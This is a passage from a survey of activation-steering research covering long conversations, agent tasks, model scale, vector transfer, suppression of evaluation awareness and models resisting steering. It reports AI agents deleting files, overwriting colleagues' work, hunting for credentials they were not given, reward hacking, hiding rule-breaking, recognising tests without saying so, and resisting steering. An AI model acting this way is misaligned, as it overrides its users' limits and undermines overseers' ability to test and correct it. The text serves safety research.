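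## Does steering hold over long conversations and agent tasks?

A steering vector might outlast a prompt in a long conversation because it adds no text for a user to argue against. But if steering damages one reply, the damage can carry into the next, because the model reads its own earlier replies and builds on them. This problem is more serious for agents, because they also act on what they have written.

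### A 20-turn test

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward five *AxBench* concepts, such as islands and geographical locations. They ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method. After the opening request, the user's messages came from a fixed list of follow-ups that made sense only given the earlier turns. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply succeeded if it scored at least 1 on both.

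The table gives the percentage of replies that met each standard, averaged over the first three turns and then over the last three.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard steering (contrastive activation addition) | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT, a method that edits several layers | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
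| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

With standard steering, the model kept bringing up the concept but got stuck repeating itself. With prompting, it wrote just as well at the end as at the start but followed the instruction less and less.

Prompts can also fail over long conversations in much larger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which an AI investigator tried to extract a password that the model was told never to reveal. None of the Claude models tested was particularly robust over many turns.

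Contrastive covariance steering, the new method from Xenos and colleagues, overtook prompting by the end of the 20 turns. Its final lead of nine points comes from about 90 replies, so it may be due to chance. Its advantage over standard steering is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers also gave the system prompt only once, and a developer could easily repeat the instruction every few turns.

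The method tries to remove anything from the vector that isn't specific to the concept. Call the average activation for the target concept *μ*ₜ, and the average of all the concepts' averages *μ*_G. The steering vector is

*v* = *P*(*μ*ₜ − *μ*_G)

where *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along certain directions. Along these directions, activations for the target concept spread widely around *μ*_G, while activations for the other concepts spread little. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues deliberately drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. The score of an unfiltered vector fell by 46%, while that of the filtered vector fell by only 12%.

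This may also explain why the method lasted longer. If a vector adds less irrelevant material to each reply, later replies have less of it to build on. Xenos and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They suggest that conversations of more than 20 turns may still need a steering strength that fades over time.

### How the damage builds up

Steering affects later replies in two ways. First, the steered text stays in the conversation, and a model that has repeated a phrase three times is likely to repeat it again. Second, the model caches some intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for every new one. If a token is steered, its cached results after the steered layer are computed from altered activations, and the model uses them when processing later tokens.

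By the twentieth turn, the model is continuing from 19 steered replies, partly through stored numbers that steering has already changed, and the program is still adding the vector. A steering strength that suits one reply may therefore be too high by then. Xenos and colleagues chose each steering method's settings based on the first reply, so a gentler setting might have worked for longer.

A simple model shows why a single reply is a poor guide. Let *D* be the damage in one reply, *c* the fraction of it that carries over to the next, and *d* the new damage that steering adds each time:

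*D*(next) = *c* · *D* + *d*

If *c* is below 1, the damage levels off at *d*/(1 − *c*), which is twice the damage of one reply when *c* is 0.5 and ten times when *c* is 0.9. If *c* is 1 or more, the damage grows without limit. A single-reply test measures only *d*, so two vectors can get the same result on it and still cause very different amounts of damage over 20 turns.

Conditional steering may help, because a model that stays on course receives no push and there is no new damage to carry over.

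### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model's behavior can also change during a conversation without any steering. *The Assistant Axis* measures such changes with a vector for the default assistant persona that developers train into chat models. To find this vector, the researchers had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play up to 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a trickster. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average activations when the model answered as itself. A high projection onto the resulting vector, the Assistant Axis, means that the model's activations resemble those of its default persona.

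The test for drift used conversations of up to 15 turns in which other AI models played the users. Each tested model had 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The projections stayed in the normal range during coding and writing, but fell well below it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. This happened in all three tested models, whichever AI played the user.

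The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the length of the conversation was not the only cause of the drift. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model can also move back. In one conversation, a user persuaded Qwen to play a broker of inside information, then asked a series of ordinary how-to questions. Qwen returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the samples. A run of repetitive steered text is probably harder to recover from, because the model itself produces the text that causes the problem.

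Drift makes harmful answers more likely. When the researchers asked a model to play a role and then made a harmful request, the projection during the role-play had a moderate correlation (0.39–0.52) with the rate of harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers, so distance isn't harmful in itself.

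The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum *τ* for the projection on the axis. With *u* as the unit vector pointing toward the assistant, the rule is

*h*′ = *h* − min(*u* · *h* − *τ*, 0) *u*

If *τ* is 4, the formula raises a projection of 2.5 to 4 and leaves a projection of 6 unchanged. In the experiments, *τ* was the 25th percentile of projections across a large set of answers, which is about the average projection for the model's ordinary replies. Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful, and the best settings used 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

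Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% across 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks and did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, each jailbreak was a single request, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how well capping works over a long conversation.

The evidence for long conversations consists of a few case studies. In one, Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind. When the same user messages were replayed with capping on, Qwen responded with appropriate caution, and Llama identified signs of serious distress.

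These results are encouraging because the cap stayed on throughout each conversation and the replies remained coherent. But the replayed user messages were fixed, and a real user would have reacted to the new replies. The researchers also picked these cases because they had gone badly, so they can't show how often capping helps or whether it makes good conversations worse. None of the models was a frontier model or used written reasoning.

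### Steering a coding agent at one decision

Anthropic ran steering experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, while preparing to release it to selected partners in April 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions during coding work, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting a colleague's changes. Anthropic collected examples from its staff's sessions, cut each session off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from that point many times.

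It then steered the continuations with several kinds of vector. The emotion vectors came from stories about characters feeling a given emotion, and vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" came from the persona-vector method. Many people would guess that a calm agent is a safer one, but the results were the opposite:

| Vectors added | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
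| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. Readings for positive emotions were higher before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think in similar sessions, and readings for negative emotions and careful traits were lower. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it stop and think, giving it a chance to notice the risk.

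Anthropic also steered with a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code, using a session in which the model had searched for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting the feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced the search for credentials, because the model increasingly called the task unsafe and refused to continue. These refusals occurred at strengths well below those that made the text incoherent.

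In some other sessions, moderate steering increased the bad behavior and stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so a small increase in its activity promotes the action and a large increase triggers refusal. If so, the effect of steering at a fixed strength depends on how active the feature already is, which can change from one step of a task to the next. A strength tuned on one step could therefore have the opposite effect on a later one.

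Anthropic found that individual features' effects on behavior also often changed between stages of post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). A developer would therefore have to repeat the steering tests after each round of training.

These experiments are unusually realistic because they use real work and a highly capable model that is less likely to recognize a staff member's session as a test. They also use the reset-and-compare method that Pope and Belrose described in 2023. But each trial tests only one decision. The unsteered model wrote everything before the cut, so steering could not have changed the plan or damaged the work up to that point.

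The experiment used only sessions that had ended in a destructive action, so fewer destructive actions after steering counts as a clear improvement. It doesn't show how steering affects most coding sessions, which don't end that way. In those, a "paranoia" vector might make the agent ask for permission at every step or abandon tasks it should finish. The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent that pauses at the cut takes the same action a few minutes later.

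### Do emotion vectors drive the behavior?

Anthropic's results don't fit easily with earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which its researchers found directions for 171 emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Hiranya Peiris of the University of Cambridge describes the experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Adding a "desperation" vector increased reward hacking, and so did subtracting a "calm" vector.

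Less calm led to more cheating in Sonnet 4.5, while more peace and relaxation led to more destructive actions in Mythos Preview. These results are compatible because the models and tasks differ. But an agent working for hours may face both an impossible test and a chance to delete something important, so a developer who makes it calmer to prevent cheating could make destructive actions more likely.

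Peiris argues that the vectors may only correlate with the real causes, which may be the model's representations of its situation, including how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from emotional stories will partly overlap with these representations. Steering with that vector would then work as a proxy, and fail when the emotion and the situation don't match.

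The "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors both reduced destructive actions, although the first represents an emotion and the second a personality trait. This makes sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. The desperation vector made Sonnet 4.5 cheat more without any outward sign of desperation. Subtracting calm also made it cheat more, but it wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and openly stated its intention to cheat.

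Another piece of evidence comes from a long run in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. Its "desperate" reading rose during failed attempts and fell when it settled on proving only a trivial case. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris finds positive emotion odd here because the model had achieved nothing, and argues that every step can be explained by a change in the model's situation, from having no way forward to having one.

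This last argument is weak, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The argument from tone isn't decisive either, because an internal state can affect a choice without affecting the wording. The point about "paranoia" and "perfectionist" is stronger, but Anthropic's own explanation also accounts for it. Both vectors increased deliberation, which reduced destructive actions.

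Peiris proposes checking emotion readings from two sessions in which Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what it had done. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and manipulation were active in those sessions, but it did not report emotion readings. If those readings are flat, monitoring emotions would miss some of the behavior that developers most want to catch. She also proposes checking whether features for reward hacking become active before desperation rises, which would suggest that desperation is a by-product.

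Both tests compare readings, so they would not settle what causes the behavior. Even if emotion readings stayed flat during concealment, emotions could still play a part in destructive actions. To test that, someone would have to change the situation while holding the emotion reading fixed, and then do the reverse.

On either account, steering works in the cases tested. The dispute matters more for long tasks, which move through many situations. In another run, Mythos Preview made 847 attempts to use a tool that returned no output. Its "frustrated" reading peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose near the end as it drafted its apology. Anthropic observed these readings without steering the run. If the vectors are proxies, a vector that controlled the agent well at the tenth attempt might not do so at the eight-hundredth.

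### Steering through whole tasks

In 2026, three groups kept steering active while agents completed entire tasks, though with much smaller models than Mythos Preview. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to steer models of 4 to 8 billion parameters toward competent action on tasks that included household chores in a text game, online shopping and simple science experiments. Standard steering used one fixed vector for each set of tasks.

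Their own method builds a new vector for each task. It looks up the agent's most similar past tasks and compares the activations from successful and failed attempts. If the agent never succeeded, it compares useful steps with repeated or invalid ones. It then adds the resulting vector at every token. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
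|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| Fixed vector (contrastive activation addition) | 18.58 | 16.84 | 22.79 |
| Vectors built for each task | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Written step-by-step workflows | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| Workflows and vectors together | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

The fixed vector made all three models worse on average, though its effect varied widely between tasks. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the success rate on household chores from 39.55% to 47.01% but cut the shopping score from 46.25 to 20.66. The task-specific vectors worked better than no help, and written instructions worked better than the vectors. Using both the vectors and the instructions worked best, so steering added something the instructions did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that text gives the agent a plan and steering helps it keep to the plan.

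Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Polished but Unresolved*, studied a failure that appears only near the end of a task. An agent planning a trip may submit an itinerary that looks complete but doesn't meet some of the user's requirements, such as a budget limit. They trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the moments just before such a submission from sound submissions and productive work, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.916.

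They first steered at single decisions, as Anthropic did. When the agent was likely to submit too early, subtracting the probe's counterpart vector raised the share of runs in which the agent kept working from 28% to 38%. Adding a written list of unmet requirements and suitable next steps raised that share to 87%. This comparison favors the text, because the list drew on correct information about which requirements were unmet.

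For whole tasks, Chen and colleagues used a program that decided how to intervene at each step based on the probe's reading. It did nothing when the reading was low, steered when it was moderate, and asked the model to write down what remained to be done when it was high. Qwen3-14B's average score on 120 travel-planning tasks was 19.0% without help, 19.9% with steering alone, 21.4% with the written summaries alone and 22.6% with both. No model produced a plan that met every requirement, with or without help.

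The timing of the summaries mattered. Asking for one at a random step lowered the score to 18.4%, and asking every three turns raised it to 20.8%. So the probe's readings helped, but asking at regular intervals, which needed no access to the model's internals, produced most of the improvement that the well-timed summaries did.

The best whole-task results for steering come from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*. They used teams of AI agents that build software together, each with its own job. Agents often did one another's work, as when a code reviewer rewrote the code instead of commenting on it. The researchers made a steering vector for each role from the difference that the role's written instructions made to the activations. They also trained a probe to estimate the probability *p* that an agent was overstepping, and steered in proportion to it:

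*h*′ = *h* + *αp* · *v*

When nothing is wrong, *p* is close to zero and the agent receives almost no push. In one example, *p* began to rise before the reviewer had written anything outside its role, early enough for steering to prevent the mistake. The table gives results for 1,200 tasks with ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, running on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality of software (0–1) | Seconds per task |
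|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 |
| Judge checks and agent retries | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 |
| Steering at fixed strength | 5.92% | 0.821 | 207 |
| Steering in proportion to *p* | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 |

Here steering outperformed both prompting and fine-tuning through a complete task, and the finished software was better. Fixed steering prevented even more overstepping but lowered quality, because it sometimes made agents that were already doing their jobs produce meaningless text. A developer who measured only overstepping would have chosen fixed steering, even though it was the worse method.

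The task suits steering well. The role instructions stayed in the prompt, so the vector reinforced what the agent had already been told to do. Nobody was trying to defeat the steering, and a mistake usually wasted time rather than causing irreversible harm. Yang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge which agents had overstepped their roles.

Zhao et al. and Yang et al. both compared constant steering with steering that adapts to the task or to the model's current state, and agents performed better with adaptive steering in both studies. But adaptive steering loses some of the simplicity that made steering attractive. Each adaptive method depends on a working probe or a library of past attempts, and it can fail when the agent meets a situation unlike those the probe or library covers.

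### What would a long-horizon test need?

These tasks were also short. Chen and colleagues' planning agent took fewer than eight turns on average even with help, and the steered ChatDev teams took about three and a half minutes per task. Agents in 2026 often work on software for hours. Their runs can include hundreds of decisions, and small failure rates add up over that many. If an agent avoids a serious mistake with probability *q* at each decision, and the decisions are independent, it gets through *n* of them without one with probability

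*q*ⁿ

If decisions were independent, an agent that avoided serious mistakes in 99% of them would complete only 13% of 200-decision runs without one. At 99.9%, the figure would be 82%. But decisions within a run aren't independent, because one bad plan can cause many errors and an agent can also notice and repair a mistake. Researchers therefore can't calculate the reliability of a long run from tests of single decisions and have to measure it on complete runs.

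Such a test would keep steering on from the first step to the last, in an environment that responds to what the agent does. It would compare the steered agent with an unsteered one and with one that receives regular written reminders, since reminders did well in the shorter tests. The researchers would have to choose the steering strength beforehand, using tasks that are not in the test. They would also need to include many ordinary tasks where the unsteered agent behaves well, and count failures to finish as well as harmful actions.

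Tests of steering on long tasks would have to record when failures occur. If harmful actions are rare in the first hour and common in the fifth, an average over the run would hide that the steering is wearing off. Measuring activations along the steering direction could help explain such a change, but only if the direction still means the same thing late in the task. Agents also write notes and files that remain after a restart clears the model's cache, so a test should check whether mistakes return when a fresh copy of the agent picks up the work.

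The sample size is the number of complete runs, so ten runs with 1,000 decisions each are only ten independent trials. By a standard rule, *n* trials without a failure put the true failure rate below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs end in serious harm would therefore take about 300 runs with no serious harm. At five hours each, that is 1,500 hours of agent time, but a developer can run 300 copies at once and have the results the same day.

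## Does steering still work in larger and more capable models?

Most models in the experiments so far have fewer than 100 billion parameters, and many have fewer than 10 billion. Belrose and Pope were forecasting how people would control far more capable systems, so their argument is weaker if steering gets harder as models improve. Size is only a rough guide to capability, because training methods also improve, but the effect of size is the easiest part of the question to test.

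### Conflicting results on size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied contrastive activation addition to the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question offered a choice between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it. They added a refusal vector at one layer at a time and recorded how far the choice moved at the best layer. The effect shrank as the models grew, and they summarized it with the curve

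*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 · *e*^(−0.42*x*)

where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three sizes, so nearly all of the drop comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can also pass through almost any three falling values. The fit is therefore weak evidence about what happens beyond 70 billion.

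Ali and colleagues suggest that a larger model does more computation after the steered layer, which weakens the vector's effect. A simpler explanation may be that the models started from different refusal rates. In all three models, pushing toward compliance had a larger effect than pushing toward refusal. Ali and colleagues attribute this to safety training having already moved the models close to maximum refusal. If the starting rates differed, the same internal push would look weaker in some models than in others, because a model that nearly always refuses has little room to refuse more.

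Beaglehole and colleagues tested 512 concepts in open models and reached the opposite conclusion. "We observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable," they wrote, according to UC San Diego. They could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

A follow-up by one of that paper's lead researchers and two others shows that such a result can depend considerably on the recipe. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same 512 concepts and one 8-billion-parameter Llama model for their main comparison. Every prompt to this model ends with a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The original recipe always read the activations at one of these tokens, and steering worked for 49.3% of the concepts. Reading at a different formatting token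 raised the figure to 61.3%.

The best token also depended on the kind of concept. For fears, such as fear of marriage, steering succeeded 10.3% of the time with the original token and 74.5% with the other one. For moods, the original token was better, at 99.0% against 72.5%. Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token separately at each layer, using the one with the most attention to the instruction that evoked the concept. This raised overall success to 78.2%. Success rose to about 95% when they also used the amount of attention as a graded label for each example and to choose which layers to steer.

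The share of concepts that could be steered in the same model rose from under half to nearly all, with no change in the model's size. A comparison that applies one method to small and large models may therefore mostly measure how well the method suits each. The useful layers also differed between models, lying in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, mostly toward the front of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and mostly toward the back of two larger Qwen models.

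### How units can create a trend

Differences in steering strength can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a steering vector has length 10. Adding it is a push of 20% in a model whose activations have length 50, but only 5% in one whose activations have length 200. A researcher who uses a multiplier of 1 in both will find the second model harder to steer because the push is a quarter as large relative to its activations. Vector lengths also differ between models, so the error can make a model look either harder or easier to steer than it is.

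In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. The unscaled steering vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activations, with no clear relation to model size. They first used a common test, applying the same multiplier at the same layer in every model and measuring the probability of the target's first token. On this test, the effect rose steadily with model size, like an ability that emerges in larger models.

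They then used a stricter measure, in which a concept passed if its vector favored its own words over those of a paired concept (e.g. Paris over Tokyo), the paired concept's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. They also scaled each steering vector to the length of the activations. The table shows the share of concepts that passed, first with the same layer and strength for all models, then with settings chosen for each model using separate concepts.

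| Settings | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all models | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chosen for each model | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The second row also covers more concepts, so only the general patterns of the two rows can be compared. The first row could be read as a decline with size, and the second is roughly flat. A researcher could therefore have reported a rise, a fall or no trend from the same five models. Raw strength only partly caused the apparent rise. The rise disappeared when Wu, Zhao and Chen corrected any one of three choices: the units, the outcome measure, or the layer and strength.

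With all three corrected, the effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. That gives an estimated total rise of 1.4 over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The effect was 17.2 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.9 in the next size up, so any trend is small compared with the differences between neighboring models. Steering also clearly worked in all five larger models the researchers tried, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters. They searched fewer settings for those models, so the results can't be used to extend the trend line.

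This does not refute Ali and colleagues, since the audit covered no Llama 2 models and tested concepts instead of refusal. But Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors to the typical difference between paired examples, which does not make the dose equal across models. The honesty results from Góral and colleagues are more relevant to developers. With their bell-curve method, honesty rose by nearly the same amount in the three Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Together, these studies give little reason to think that size alone makes steering much easier or harder, at least up to about 70 billion parameters. They do show that developers have to find the settings again for each model.

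### Can a small model's vector steer a large one?

If models of different sizes represent concepts in similar ways, developers could find a direction in a small model and reuse it in a large one. The two models' activations have different lengths and different axes, so the vector first needs translating. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a simple map is enough. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a matrix *A* and an offset *b* so that

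*h*(large) ≈ *A* · *h*(small) + *b*

A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the offset cancels in principle:

(*Aμ*₊ + *b*) − (*Aμ*₋ + *b*) = *A*(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) = *Av*

Bello and colleagues used maps fitted on ten million tokens of ordinary text to transfer steering vectors from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one. A transferred vector for reducing refusals worked about as well as one made in the larger model, though they tested only 15 harmful requests at each steering strength. In most of the multiple-choice tasks they took from Tan and colleagues, transferred vectors changed the answers in much the same way as vectors made in the larger model.

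The hypothesis applies to models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, and note that another group got mixed or negative results with maps of this kind.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested a much larger gap, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, and many of these checks leave the answer unchanged, so Vitenko wanted a vector that would discourage checking. He used a pair of trained models, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns a description back into an activation. At 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, he replaced the predicted doubt in the description with a prediction that the solution would continue. He averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt activations to get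 the vector.

He then mapped this vector into three larger Qwen3 models and added it at paragraph breaks in their reasoning, starting after the first 256 tokens. Steering strengths are relative to the length of the activation. The last two columns cover 128 competition problems, and the earlier columns cover 400 easier problems.

| Model | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | Unsteered accuracy, competition problems | Accuracy change, competition problems (points) |
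|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 50.0% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 72.7% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 76.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 83.4% | −5.6 |

The direction transferred very well. Random vectors put through the same maps made the answers longer. In the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, the transferred vector saved more tokens than a difference-of-averages vector computed from the larger model's own activations.

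Steering hardly changed the larger models' accuracy on the easier problems, but they solved nearly all of those problems anyway. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy at every model size. The largest model lost fewer points than the smallest, but its error rate rose by a larger proportion. It went from 16.6% to 22.2%, an increase of a third, while the smallest model's went from 50% to 57%, an increase of a seventh. Harder problems probably need more of the checks that the vector removes, though Vitenko did not separate this from other effects of steering. Two attempts to suppress only the useless checks did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and length.

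### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Anthropic has tested steering on much more capable models than any of these. Besides its experiments on destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview, it has used steering to check whether its safety tests can be trusted. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and its answers may not show that it recognized the test.

Anthropic looked for this unstated awareness in Mythos Preview with a tool that describes in words the model's activations just before each reply. The conversations came from automated audits, in which another AI tries to draw out bad behavior. In scenarios that didn't mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, usually unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any sign of it.

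In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused and explained the danger of nuclear proliferation as though the request were real, but the description of its activations identified the conversation as a safety evaluation. Anthropic also built an ordinary probe for evaluation awareness, but the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so neither tool gives a reliable count of how often the model recognized a test.

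The steering experiments used an early version of the model. Anthropic made three vectors from pairs of matching prompts. One contrasted agents that recognized a test with agents that did not, another contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that doesn't. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to one-tenth of the typical activation length in the middle of the model, which was about the most they could use before the outputs became strange. For comparison, they steered with vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

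With the awareness vectors subtracted, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests. The model also followed harmful instructions from system prompts somewhat more often. Average deception scores rose slightly, but only because of small changes in ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

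The ordinary audits may have made Mythos Preview look slightly better than it was, mainly at resisting misuse. That is the natural reading, but the vectors may also have removed some of the model's suspicion of users. A model that notices a contrived request may also be noticing that the user is acting in bad faith. If one direction represents some of both, subtracting it makes the model more trusting as well as less aware of the test, which would explain why cooperation with misuse rose most. The control using sentences about trains does not rule this out, because those sentences have nothing to do with suspicion. Vectors for distrust of a user in plainly real situations would make a better control.

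The small effects on deception and power-seeking are reassuring only if steering removed most of the model's awareness of being tested. The model mentioned being tested less often after steering, but this is incomplete evidence, since most of the awareness Anthropic found was unstated. A stricter experiment would require a model whose behavior outside tests is already known, so that researchers can check whether steering produces the same behavior during tests.

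### What later models add

Anthropic began this kind of test before Mythos Preview. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers suppressing evaluation awareness both in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer audits. The results for Mythos Preview were consistent with those for earlier models. Anthropic could build working vectors for a more capable model in the same way, which is some evidence that the method keeps working from one model generation to the next.

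However, the problem the method addresses has grown. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, and that it did not always put either into words. Awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in real use. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, so it seems to influence at least the style of the model's work.

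Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. According to Anthropic, its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behavior. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

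Anthropic also briefly planned to use steering as a safeguard in a product. When it released Claude Fable 5, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model, without telling the user, to keep the model from helping to develop competing frontier models. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. Such requests now go visibly to a weaker model. This suggests that Anthropic considered steering practical in a frontier model used by the public, but it doesn't show how well the safeguard worked.

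### Do capable models notice or resist steering?

A model that can recognize a test might also recognize that someone is altering its activations. Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiments suggest that models can sometimes detect this. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can also recover from steering.

The researchers gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 requests to explain how to do something, such as organize a closet, and steered them toward an unrelated subject, such as cooking terms. They set the steering strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt at an answer averaged 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku then looked for answers in which the steered model openly started again.

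When steered, Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. In one case, the researchers asked the model to explain probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although it brought in a law of optics. No model started again in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering caused the restarts.

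Part of this recovery comes from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than a steered model did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. But reading its own text doesn't fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic after correcting itself, with the vector still active. McKenzie and colleagues also had the steered model continue from on-topic text of the same length that was not its own correction. It improved 2.1 times as much when it continued from its own correction. They estimate that the recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery.

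Some features inside the model seem to contribute to these restarts. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder features cut the share of answers with restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features had no such effect. Instructions had a much larger effect. When the 70-billion-parameter model was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers with restarts rose to 31.7% and the share with successful recoveries rose to 14.8%. The instruction helped larger models more than smaller ones.

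Only one of the five models resisted steering much, so the results don't establish that resistance grows with capability. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also steered the 70-billion-parameter model about 41% of the way through its layers, earlier than any of the others, which left more layers in which to counteract the steering. Resistance occurred only at moderate strengths. Weaker steering caused too little disruption to correct, and stronger steering left the model unable to write a coherent correction.

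Resistance at a rate of 3.8% doesn't prevent most uses of steering. The vectors in this experiment also produced text that plainly didn't fit the request, which gave the model something to correct, whereas text from an honesty vector would usually look like a good answer. Resistance could matter more when researchers steer a model toward behavior that its training discourages, such as when they suppress evaluation awareness to see whether it will misbehave. A model that recovers partway through will look safer than it is. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same ability could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, because the model cannot distinguish harmful from helpful steering.

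### Can each generation help control the next?

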